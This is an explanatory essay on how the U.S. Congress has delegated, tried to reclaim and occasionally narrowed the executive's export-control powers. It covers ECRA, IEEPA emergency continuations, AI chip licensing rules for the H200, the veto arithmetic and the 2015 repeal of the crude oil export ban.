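# Congressional reform and repeal of the executive's export-control powers

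## What export power has Congress delegated, and what would taking it back require?

Export controls are legal limits on the goods, software and technical knowledge that people may send out of a country. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated most decisions about exports by statute to the president and to agencies that answer to the president. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, used this delegated authority to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. It wrote those limits as agency rules, which it can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to narrow, redirect or reclaim the export power, but most attempts have failed.

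Article I of the Constitution lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" but forbids any tax on exports. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* that, because exports cannot be taxed, the government has had to limit exports of arms and technology through quotas and bans. It did so rarely, and mostly in wartime, until 1940, when Congress authorised the president to control exports of military equipment. A comprehensive peacetime system followed in 1949.

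Congress delegates export decisions for practical reasons. Whether a particular buyer may have a particular machine depends on engineering detail and intelligence reports that change from month to month. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) describes a division of labour in which the executive makes these detailed, time-sensitive decisions and Congress supplies the policy framework. Some opponents of new chip legislation object that it would intrude on the president's own constitutional power over foreign affairs. Khawam answers that the president's authority over dual-use and defence exports comes from statutes. The history supports this, since presidents relied on another statute when one export statute lapsed.

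### Three statutes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses their export. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA) covers weapons and other defence articles, which the State Department licenses.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions, including exports, in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The power is not based on a list of items. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. Presidents used IEEPA to keep the dual-use controls in force for most of the 24 years before ECRA, while the previous law, the Export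 Administration Act of 1979, had lapsed.

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling probably has little effect on export limits. The majority relied on the fact that IEEPA's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, but the list does mention exportation, next to the verbs "prevent or prohibit". Three justices went further and said a president needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of such consequence. A company could try that argument against a novel export rule, but ECRA explicitly orders the president to control exports.

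### One chip's route to a licence

An exporter of Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI systems, first classifies it under the Commerce Control List, in which BIS gives each entry a code and a reason for control. The H200 falls under 3A090, an entry for advanced computing chips. The code, the destination and the buyer determine whether the exporter needs a licence, and a sale of the H200 to China requires one.

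The outcome of an application then depends on the licensing policy, which tells officials whether to favor approval or refusal. Until January 2026, these applications faced a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case review, in which officials judge each application without presuming a refusal. The change covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 (a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips must also be exported from the United States. Shipments straight from a foreign factory to China still face the presumption of denial.

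The applicant must certify that shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must also certify that the buyer screens the people who use the chips remotely, and that an independent laboratory in the United States tests samples before export. Without the certification, or a commitment to supply it before export, the presumption of denial applies.

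Commerce then has nine days to decide the application, ask for more information or refer it to other departments, according to Fergusson and colleagues. State, Defense and Energy may each review it and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial; a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee, selected by the Secretary of Commerce, decides within 14 days. A dissenting department has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes within 11 days. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also has 11 days to decide, and a member of that board has five days to take the case to the president. These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for the whole interagency process, although some requests suspend the time limit and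 the president has no deadline.

No member of Congress takes part at any stage of export licensing. The procedure comes from a 1995 executive order. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), as it stands in the U.S. Code, supports that order only with a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with it.

BIS expected the January change in licensing policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year. It reasoned that firms apply more readily when they do not face a presumption of denial. Such a presumption therefore has much of the effect of a ban, and BIS can replace it by amending a paragraph of its regulations.

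### What ECRA grants and what it withholds

Under ECRA's central provision, the president "shall control" exports of items under American jurisdiction to carry out a statement of policy. In the U.S. Code, that statement lists its aims in ten paragraphs. The aims include stopping the spread of weapons, preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and strengthening the defence industrial base. They also include keeping American firms competitive in world markets and weighing the economic cost of every control. An eleventh paragraph allows the president to use the authority only to further all these aims.

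The policy statement constrains the executive only loosely because its aims conflict. An administration can cite military superiority to ban a chip or competitiveness to allow its sale. BIS justified its looser H200 policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Neither the policy statement nor the grant of authority specifies a chip or a performance threshold. Commerce may also create exceptions to its own licence requirements, revoke licences, and take any other necessary step that the law does not prohibit.

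Congress had to renew the earlier export laws from time to time to keep the power in force. ECRA has no expiry date, so the power now lasts until Congress votes to end it.

The act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS need not publish a draft, invite comments or delay a rule's effect, and the H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. The exemption also covers the law's provisions on judicial review, except mainly in proceedings over civil penalties. The National Academies observed that the 1979 act was the only major export control statute that shielded Commerce from this kind of review. Neither a chipmaker that dislikes a ban nor a security analyst who dislikes a sale can bring the ordinary lawsuit against an agency, so both take their complaints to Congress.

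ECRA withholds some powers from Commerce, including the power to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. This ban has become relevant because the Trump administration wants the Treasury to receive a share of the proceeds from chip sales to China. Its January 2026 policy came with a 25 percent tariff on covered chips bound for China, and Khawam notes that critics question whether the charge is legal. A tariff falls on imports, so in form this one is neither a licence fee nor an export tax, whatever its effect. A 2025 bill in Congress would forbid the government to collect revenue shares or fees for export licences. Its drafters cited both the fee ban and the constitutional ban on export taxes.

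Congress also kept a right to information. Under the original terms in the U.S. Code (2019), Commerce must report to Congress by 31 December each year on licensing times, enforcement, changes to the rules and the effects of the controls. The president must notify one committee in each chamber before amending the export regulations, though the text sets no minimum notice period. The chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand any licence file, but committee members may disclose confidential contents only if the full committee determines that withholding them is against the national interest.

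In August 2025 the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) required another report from Commerce, due within a year and annually after that. For each application in the Act's scope, Commerce must give two committees the names of the exporter and the end user, the item and its estimated value, the decision, the date of submission, and the results of any checks on how buyers use the goods. Only the report's aggregate statistics are public, and Commerce has to report only if funds are available.

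The report covers only buyers that are in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and are also on one of two BIS lists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. It does not cover sales to buyers that are only on the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, which includes the internet firm Tencent. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), pointed out that the committees could already have asked for everything in the report. The act did not change any export controls or licensing policy, but it means the committees no longer have to ask, which helps when they do not know which file to request.

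### Five ways to take power back

Congress can reclaim export power through outright repeal, a sunset, a mandatory rule, a review period or a reporting duty. These options differ most in what happens if Congress takes no further action after passing the law.

Congress could repeal ECRA outright, as ECRA itself repealed most of the 1979 act. But ECRA leaves other export laws in place, and repealing it alone would too, so a president could declare an emergency and rebuild the controls under IEEPA. To prevent that, Congress would also have to amend IEEPA. Repeal would also poorly serve members who want fewer chips to reach China, because it would remove the legal basis for the restrictions along with the executive's power.

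A sunset is a date on which a law or power expires unless Congress renews it. Congress can also put a sunset on a restriction, as it did in April 2024 when it extended American export rules to many foreign-made items bound for Iran that derive from American technology. That provision expires after seven years. A statutory restriction can still leave the executive discretion. Under this one, the Secretary of Commerce may waive the requirements in the national interest by sending four committees a report explaining why.

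Congress can decide in advance which exports to block by writing a mandatory rule into law. ECRA already requires Commerce to deny a licence for activities that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would require denial, with no waiver, for chips more powerful than the H200 if their destination is China or another country of concern. Such a rule stays in force without further action, but companies can design products that fall just outside its definitions. Nvidia designed an earlier chip, the H20, to fall just below the thresholds then in force. The bill's drafters tried to prevent a repeat by applying a lower threshold to chips that first go on sale after 1 January 2026.

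A review period delays the decision but leaves it with the executive. Under the same bill, Commerce would have to notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing H200-class chips for China. Congress could use that time to block the licence with a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers must pass and the president can veto. The AECA has the same design for major arms sales. ECRA requires 30 days' notice before a licence for a state sponsor of terrorism but has no procedure for disapproval. If Congress does nothing during the review period, the export may go ahead.

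Reporting requirements do not return any decisions to Congress, but they may provide material for a hearing or a later bill. They are also easier to enact. For example, President Trump signed the 2025 transparency act four weeks after the Senate passed it.

### The veto

Congress once had an easier way to cancel executive decisions. For decades it wrote legislative vetoes into statutes, which let one chamber, or both, overturn a decision without the president. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration authorities suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives, acting alone as the immigration statute allowed, voted to undo the suspension. The Court held that a vote that alters people's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto. The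 same reasoning invalidated two-chamber vetoes, which also bypassed the president. IEEPA originally contained a legislative veto, as John Vecchione noted on the podcast Unwritten Law, so Congress delegated the emergency power on the understanding that it could cancel particular uses without the president's agreement, an ability it lost after *Chadha*.

In the tariff case, Justice Gorsuch was troubled that the president both receives the delegated power and can veto any bill to take it back. He saw this as a reason for courts to be wary of reading delegations broadly. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, finds the point compelling, but he is not a neutral observer, since he had filed a brief in the case that made the same argument.

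The size of the obstacle is easy to work out. To override a veto, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber must agree. With all 100 senators voting, 66 votes fall just short and 67 are enough, so 34 senators can sustain a veto. With all 435 representatives voting, two-thirds is exactly 290. That means 145 opponents lose and 146 win. If $n$ members vote, the blocking number is

$$\lfloor n/3 \rfloor + 1,$$

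so if ten senators stay away it drops to 31. One chamber is enough to save the veto, and 34 senators are about 6 percent of the 535 members of Congress.

Political scientists call the legislator whose vote decides an override the veto pivot. In a ranking of all senators from most to least willing to override, the pivot is the 67th. A bill that the president supports needs 218 votes in a full House and, in the Senate, usually 60 to end debate. Presidential opposition raises those requirements by 72 votes in the House, to 290, and by seven in the Senate, to 67. Most of the extra votes generally have to come from the president's own party.

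With a review period, Congress faces a possible veto when it creates the period and again whenever it tries to stop a sale. With a mandatory rule, it faces one only when it enacts the rule. After that, the president needs majorities in both chambers to pass a new act repealing the rule. A sunset on a delegated power, once enacted, also shifts the burden to the president, who needs majorities to renew the power when it expires and can't use a veto to preserve it. However, a president who can declare an emergency under IEEPA may not need those majorities.

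## How did the export power outlive the law that granted it?

Between September 1990 and August 2018, the Export Administration Act of 1979 (EAA) was in force for only about two years, yet the dual-use controls it authorised never stopped. Whenever the act expired, the president declared a national emergency and told the Commerce Department to keep applying the same regulations. An expiry date is supposed to make the executive return to Congress, but here it mostly failed to because presidents could use another statute.

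### From a temporary act to a standing system

Congress thought of peacetime export controls as temporary when it passed the Export Control Act of 1949. Food, chemicals and raw materials were still scarce after the war, and the Cold War had begun. The act let the president restrict exports to prevent shortages, support foreign policy or protect national security. Wallerstein and Snyder, in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace two lasting principles to the act: the executive had broad authority to decide which products and technical data needed a licence, and its rules were largely exempt from public comment and almost immune from judicial review. Congress renewed the act seven times between 1951 and 1965, usually without amendment. In 1962, however, it amended the act to let the president restrict goods that added to an adversary's economic potential as well as its military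 potential.

The first serious revision came in 1969, when relations with the Soviet Union were easing and exports mattered more to the American economy. The Export Administration Act of 1969 replaced what the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* calls a near-embargo. Congress asked officials to balance trade against security, and for the first time recommended that they consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. The Nixon administration preferred to keep controls and offer to relax them in return for changes in Soviet behaviour, and the act left it free to do so. Congress then set a 90-day limit for some licence reviews in 1974 and stricter limits in 1977, without much success.

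The 1979 act was a full rewrite. It required Commerce to lift a national security control once officials found that foreign suppliers offered a comparable item in sufficient quantity, unless the president decided that lifting it would harm national security. Controls imposed for foreign policy reasons expired after a year unless the president extended them. In both cases, the president alone could decide to keep the control. Three months after the act became law, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter used the act to restrict grain sales to the Soviet Union and refuse all pending and future licences for technology exports there.

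Congress went further in 1985 by protecting existing contracts from new foreign policy controls. President Reagan had blocked equipment for Soviet oil and gas projects after Poland's government imposed martial law, which prevented American firms from fulfilling contracts they had already signed. The 1985 amendments also ended licensing for less advanced goods going to allies in CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their controls, and limited Commerce's power to refuse licences for goods available abroad. Wallerstein and Snyder describe these amendments, and another set in 1988, as attempts to micromanage the executive. They judge that Congress was poorly equipped to force fundamental change on an unwilling administration. They seem right about the overall direction of policy, although the contract rule did limit the executive.

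### How an emergency replaced a statute

Presidents used emergency powers to fill gaps in export law before the 1979 act. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 was a wartime law, but by the 1970s it also let the president regulate dealings in foreign property during a declared national emergency. When the 1969 act expired for short periods in 1972, 1974 and 1976, Presidents Nixon and Ford used the 1917 law to keep the export regulations in force. They didn't need to declare a new emergency, because the one President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War was still in effect.

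In 1982 a federal appeals court held that the president could keep the export regulations in force under the 1917 law after the act expired. Spawr Optical Research, a Californian company, had sold laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence, and argued that the regulations had lapsed with the act in September 1976. The court rejected that argument and upheld the convictions.

By then Congress had tried to stop presidents from using the 1917 law in this way. In 1977 it confined new uses of those powers to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies. A House report that year criticized presidents for turning the older provision "into something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917", a passage the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in its 2026 tariff decision. Casey and Rennack (2024) report in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that some people now similarly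 question whether IEEPA's oversight provisions are strong enough for the powers it grants.

IEEPA required a new declaration for each emergency. Reagan used it to continue export controls in October 1983, less than four months after the *Chadha* ruling, and again from March 1984 until the 1985 amendments. *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls*, by the lawyers Harris and Bialos, examines whether the lapse of an American statute could count as a national emergency.

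The EAA expired at the end of September 1990. President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over the "unusual and extraordinary threat" that its expiry posed to the country's security, foreign policy and economy. He continued the existing regulations under IEEPA by executive order. The control list, licensing officers and application forms stayed the same, and only the legal authority changed. The president had to report to Congress on the emergency and publish a notice each year to keep it from ending on its anniversary.

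This reasoning is weakest on the source of the threat, which IEEPA requires to be mainly foreign. Congress's failure to pass a bill set off the emergency. The best defence of the declaration is that foreign governments would have gained free access to sensitive American goods, so the danger was foreign even if the cause was domestic. The official wording did not make this distinction. In his 2001 *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency*, President George W. Bush attributed the threat to the lapse itself.

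*Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) dates the first of the later lapses to September 1990. Other accounts give 1989, the expiry date in the 1985 amendments before Congress postponed it by a year. From the lapse on, the legal basis changed eight times.

| Date | Event | Legal basis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1990 | The EAA expires and George H. W. Bush declares an emergency | IEEPA |
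| March 1993 | Congress extends the EAA to June 1994 | EAA |
| 30 June 1994 | The extension expires and President Clinton declares an emergency | IEEPA |
| July 1994 | Congress extends the EAA to 20 August 1994 | EAA |
| 19 August 1994 | Clinton declares another emergency as the act is about to expire | IEEPA |
| 13 November 2000 | Clinton signs an extension to 20 August 2001 | EAA |
| 17 August 2001 | George W. Bush declares an emergency as the act is about to expire | IEEPA |
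| 13 August 2018 | President Trump signs ECRA | ECRA |

Congress extended the act in 1993, 1994 and 2000 to give itself time to write a new law. After 2001 Congress stopped extending the act, and three presidents renewed the same emergency every year for 17 years.

### What was weaker under IEEPA

In *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001), the Senate Banking Committee, which was responsible for export law, called IEEPA "a poor instrument" for running export controls indefinitely. Its clearest weakness was its penalties. Under the EAA, a company that wilfully broke the rules faced a fine of up to $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. Under IEEPA the maximum was $50,000. For an illegal sale worth $10 million, the maximum fine therefore fell from $50 million to an amount that a large exporter would hardly notice. The maximum civil penalty for breaching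 national security controls fell from $100,000 to $10,000.

Commerce's enforcement agents also lost their own police powers, such as making arrests and executing search warrants. To act as law enforcement officers, they had to become special deputy U.S. marshals, which took time and money. IEEPA did not explicitly provide for keeping licence applications confidential or for the rules that forbid American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries. Fergusson and colleagues also list a diplomatic drawback, since American officials were urging Russia, China and others to strengthen their export laws while the United States had let its own expire.

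The government's exposure to lawsuits is harder to assess. A president cannot recreate the EAA's bar on most judicial review by executive order, so exporters in principle gained a right to sue that Congress had denied them. But the important challenges were over the secrecy of export records, and the government won them. In 2001 a federal appeals court in Atlanta let Commerce withhold export records from a newspaper, relying on the extension that Congress had passed a few months earlier. In 2003 an appeals court in Washington ruled the same way against the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, even though the act had expired again.

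These defects gave supporters of a new law their best practical argument, but Congress gradually removed it by addressing the defects separately. In 2007 it raised the maximum criminal fine under IEEPA to $1 million and the maximum civil penalty to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A 2010 law on Iran sanctions restored the police powers of Commerce's agents. Both measures were reasonable in themselves, but each made the emergency system more workable and a new export act less urgent.

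### Four rewrites that failed

Four bills to replace or overhaul the EAA came fairly close to becoming law between 1990 and 2002. The president did not sign one. Of the others, one stalled in a Senate committee, one on the way to the Senate floor and one in the House. None would have given Congress the decision over particular exports. Fergusson and colleagues observe that the national security title of the 2001 bill did not prohibit any export or require the administration to refuse any licence, and left the choice of goods and destinations to the executive, as the 1979 act had. The disputes were about how tightly to constrain that choice and which department should make it.

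Congress passed the Omnibus Export Amendments Act in October 1990, a few weeks after the Export Administration Act had expired. The bill loosened controls on trade with allies and the newly democratic countries of Eastern Europe, and it required sanctions on companies and countries that spread or used chemical or biological weapons. Exporters wanted the looser controls, while the sanctions appealed to members alarmed by Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and invaded Kuwait that August.

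President Bush objected to the word "mandatory" because he thought it interfered with his conduct of foreign policy. On 16 November he refused to sign the bill. Congress had adjourned, so this was a pocket veto, which killed the bill without giving members a chance to override it. On the same day he used IEEPA to order his own chemical weapons sanctions, keeping the discretion that the bill would have removed. Congress enacted chemical weapons sanctions separately in 1991, with a waiver for the president, but failed to revive the rest of the rewrite.

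Toby Roth, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the next serious attempt, H.R. 361, on the first day of the 1995–96 Congress. Earlier bills had failed because members focused on defence fought with members focused on business, so Roth brought the House National Security Committee into the drafting. Talks between the committees and the Clinton administration took 14 months. Machine-tool makers, aerospace companies, chemical manufacturers and farm groups supported the resulting bill, and the House passed it on 16 July 1996 under a procedure normally used for uncontroversial bills.

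Speeches in the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 1996* (1996) suggest that House members could agree on a law as long as the executive settled the questions that divided them. Sam Gejdenson, the senior Democrat in the debate, would neither oppose the bill nor endorse it. He complained that an American exporter could still wait half a year for a licence while German and Japanese competitors sold the same technology with little delay. Tom Campbell, a California Republican, said the bill left out encryption partly because including it might have prevented passage. Donald Manzullo of Illinois noted that the bill gave the administration discretion over the definition of a dual-use item and the test for foreign availability, two of the most contentious issues in the field. He also saw no need for the bill to relax computer controls, because the administration had already done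 so by regulation.

Doug Bereuter of Nebraska argued that Congress had no influence over the balance between security and commerce while the president ran export controls under emergency powers. The Senate Banking Committee received the bill on 17 July and held a hearing, but took no further action before Congress adjourned in October. The administration supported most of the bill but disliked some provisions, including one that would have let private parties sue over boycott violations.

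The Senate Banking Committee then wrote its own bill, S. 1712, under Michael Enzi, a Wyoming Republican. It held seven hearings in the first half of 1999, circulated two drafts and approved the bill by 20 votes to 0 on 23 September. The full Senate never voted on it. The chairmen of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Governmental Affairs and Intelligence committees placed holds on the bill, according to *The Export Administration Act* (Fergusson 2003). A hold is an informal notice that a senator will object if the leadership brings up a bill. All four chairmen were Republicans, like Enzi, and the Intelligence chairman, Richard Shelby, also sat on the Banking Committee.

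Critics of the bill objected mainly to a new test called mass-market status. If sellers offered an item in large volume to many buyers through ordinary distribution channels, Commerce would have to remove it from the list of national security controls. Commerce would also have to remove items available from foreign suppliers, though the president could set aside either finding. High-technology companies saw these provisions as the bill's main benefit. They argued that when only the United States controlled a technology, buyers still got it from a foreign rival. Critics replied that almost any product could qualify for mass-market status, including items useful for building weapons. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project warned that the foreign availability test would permit sales of "anything a controlled country can purchase from a rogue buyer".

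Critics reasonably objected to the breadth of the test, since sales volume is a poor guide to whether an item is dangerous. The power to set findings aside partly addressed that concern, but it also meant the bill would not have bound a determined president. Negotiators considered exempting some articles from both tests but could not agree before the session ended. Congress instead extended the old act until August 2001.

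**S. 149.** Enzi tried again in January 2001. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, wrote to the committee on 21 March that the new administration would support the bill if the committee accepted certain changes. The committee accepted them the next day and approved the bill by 19 votes to 1, with Shelby opposed. One amendment would have made the law expire in September 2004 unless the president sent Congress a report on how it was working and either proposed reforms or certified that none were necessary. The bill would also have raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $5 million or ten times the value of the exports, whichever was greater, and put the timetable for licence reviews into statute. The Senate passed it on 6 September 2001 by 85 votes to 14.

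The bill stalled in the House, where three committees considered it. The International Relations Committee had already added 35 amendments on 1 August 2001. The Armed Services Committee approved its own version in March 2002 by 44 votes to 6, with changes that strengthened the Defense Department's role in licensing. The Intelligence Committee held hearings but made no changes. According to Fergusson, the administration strongly opposed both sets of amendments and stood by the Senate bill. The House never voted on any version. The terrorist attacks of 11 September, five days after the Senate vote, probably made members warier of relaxing controls, but the attacks can't be the whole explanation because most of the House amendments came before them. The House voted in November 2001 to revive the old act temporarily, but the Senate did not take up the measure.

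Later attempts were smaller. A 2005 bill by Henry Hyde, the chairman of the House International Relations Committee, would have extended the old act for two years and revised penalties and enforcement, but Congress did not consider it. In 2009 President Obama ordered a review of the whole system. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, proposed a single control list, licensing agency, computer system and enforcement centre. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the administration planned to do the preparatory work first and go to Congress only for the final phase. The administration used existing authority to move many items from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list. The single licensing agency, which would probably have needed legislation, was never created.

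### Why ECRA passed in 2018

Representatives Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a new export control bill in February 2018, and it became law within six months. By then, members of both parties believed that Chinese companies were acquiring American technology that could strengthen China's armed forces. This concern is usually credited for the bill's passage, but it can't be the only reason, because Congress was also worried about China in 1999. In May of that year, a House select committee under Christopher Cox reported on Chinese acquisition of American military technology and recommended re-enacting the EAA, but the four chairmen stopped S. 1712 months later.

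The difference was in what the bills would do about China. Enzi's bill would have released widely available goods from control, so senators who feared China had reason to block it. The 2018 bill was tied to an effort to tighten controls. In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger had introduced legislation to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Their first draft would also have let the committee review some deals in which American companies shared technology with foreign partners, such as joint ventures abroad.

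Technology companies objected that having an investment committee review their foreign partnerships would duplicate export controls. The compromise removed those partnerships from the investment bill, and ECRA instead required the executive to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. This gave business a reason to support an export control law, since the alternative was review by the committee. Members who wanted a tougher policy towards China got both the investment law and ECRA.

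ECRA also avoided the old disputes. It had no mass-market test that would force Commerce to release goods from control. It left the procedure for settling disagreements between departments to the 1995 executive order, so Congress did not have to decide how much power the Defense Department should have. Existing regulations stayed in force, so exporters did not face a new system when the law took effect.

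Both measures passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, whose final version the House approved by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, and a member who objects to one part of it must weigh that objection against the whole defence programme. Provisions can still be dropped before the final version, however. In 2004 the House version contained two provisions on dual-use exports, including one that would have required licences for controlled goods going to countries that had previously exported such goods to China, but the final bill contained neither. Because ECRA was part of the NDAA, it did not need its own floor time in the Senate, where S. 1712 had died. The bargain over investment screening probably got it into the final text.

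### Could IEEPA fill the gap again?

If Congress repealed ECRA and left IEEPA alone, a president could probably restore most controls on physical goods within days. *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case, makes the legal basis for doing so more secure in some respects. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that three of the six justices who rejected the tariffs, led by Justice Kagan, found that the ordinary meaning of "regulate" does not cover taxation, and emphasised that none of IEEPA's other powers raises revenue. Refusing an export licence does not raise revenue either. The three dissenters read "regulate" more broadly, so they would presumably accept export controls too.

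The other three justices in the majority, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century. Presidents had used it for export controls from 1983 onwards, so the history supports that use. The majority also described IEEPA's verbs as covering sanctions on foreigners and "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". It did not define the outer limits of the power, and the case did not involve an export control.

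Under the ruling, a president who falls back on IEEPA could refuse to license a chip sale, but would have trouble using the same power to approve the sale in return for a share of the proceeds. The majority noted that if "regulate" included taxation, IEEPA would also authorise the export taxes that the Constitution forbids.

A deliberate repeal would also differ from the lapses of 1990 to 2018. Congress had extended the EAA several times and never voted to end the controls, so presidents could plausibly say they were preserving what Congress wanted. After a repeal, a company could argue that Congress wanted the controls to end. The Supreme Court gave weight to congressional acceptance of executive action in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 case about claims against Iran, but the 2026 majority called that decision exceedingly narrow. The government would answer that IEEPA still lists "exportation"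 and that repealing one statute does not implicitly amend another. That answer would probably prevail, although a court might examine the claimed emergency more closely. In the part of the opinion that only three justices joined, Roberts repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and pointed out that the first IEEPA emergency, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in effect more than four decades later.

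The fallback would be least reliable for AI models. IEEPA does not let the president restrict "information or informational materials", which include publications and films. Congress made an exception for material already under certain export controls, but defined it by reference to the EAA. If ECRA were also repealed, a developer could argue that no export statute remained to trigger the exception, and that a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are information. No court has ruled on that argument. In 2020, however, two federal district courts relied partly on the protection for informational materials when they blocked the Trump administration's IEEPA restrictions on the video app TikTok.

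A chip is clearly a good, and a Chinese buyer has the property interest in it that IEEPA requires. Nvidia would have a better argument if it challenged the procedure behind a Commerce rule. Without ECRA's exemption from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the company could ask a court to set the rule aside as arbitrary.

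## When has Congress removed or narrowed an export power to let goods flow?

While the general rewrites of export law failed, Congress took power away from the president over exports of information in 1988 and 1994, food and medicine in 2000, and crude oil in 2015. None of the bills introduced from 1993 to 1999 to loosen controls on encryption exports became law, but the Clinton administration used regulation to grant most of what their supporters wanted.

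### Crude oil

Congress ordered the ban on crude oil exports in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. It was responding to the oil crisis that began in October 1973, when Arab producers stopped shipments to the United States. The price of imported crude rose from about $4 a barrel to an average of $12.50 in 1974. Under section 103 of the act, the president "may" restrict exports of coal, refined petroleum products and some other energy goods, but "shall" prohibit exports of crude oil and natural gas. The president could exempt crude or gas exports he found consistent with the national interest.

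Presidents used that exemption for oil going to Canada and for some Californian heavy crude, among others. They also stopped restricting coal and refined products. By 2014, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *To Adapt to Changing Crude Oil Market Conditions* (2015), the country was exporting 351,000 barrels of crude a day, about 4 percent of its production. President Obama could probably have exempted much more without asking Congress, but the oil companies wanted a change that did not depend on him.

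They had little reason to want one until about 2010, because production was falling. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and output rose by nearly 80 percent between January 2010 and April 2015. Shale oil is light, while many American refineries were equipped for heavier grades. At times in 2011, the main American grade sold for $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce partly blamed the export ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113* attributed most of the gap to a shortage of pipelines from the new oilfields. That explanation seems more plausible, because the gap had almost closed by January 2016, when exports had barely begun.

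Free exports still protected producers against steep discounts on domestic oil. Sending a barrel abroad cost about $6 to $8, so with a $30 discount a trader could clear more than $20 by exporting it. Traders would keep buying until the discount shrank to roughly the cost of shipping. Producers who never exported would gain too, and refiners who bought cheap domestic oil would lose. Drivers had less at stake than opponents of repeal feared, because fuel prices follow the world market. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported estimates that repeal would cut fuel prices by 1.5 to 13 cents a gallon.

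Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, introduced a repeal bill in February 2015. The House passed it in October by 261 votes to 159, which was 19 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the White House's threatened veto. Republicans had to offer Democrats concessions to get further.

Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had already said in August that he saw room for a deal if Democrats got extensions of the tax credits for renewable energy, according to E&E News' *Landmark exports deal was months in the making*. Reid told Reuters (2015) that for him the oil question was "a way of trying to do some other things". Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, and two Democrats from oil states, Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, had worked on an agreement for more than a year. By 15 December, Fortune (2015) reported, the oil ban was the last major obstacle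 to a bill that would keep the government open.

Republicans got the repeal and Democrats got five-year extensions of the wind and solar credits. The wind credit also had support from Great Plains lawmakers in both parties, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who objected, called the repeal a Christmas present for oil companies in a speech printed as *Tax Break Parity*. Another Democratic senator argued in the Congressional Record (2015) that the credits would protect more than 100,000 jobs and that oil exports would not cancel out the credits' effect on pollution.

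Two smaller groups also received compensation. Owners of American-flagged ships had asked for a guaranteed share of the oil cargoes, but Congress instead raised a defence subsidy from $3.1 million to about $5 million per ship per year. Independent refiners got a larger tax deduction, worth at most 1.575 percent of their oil transport costs.

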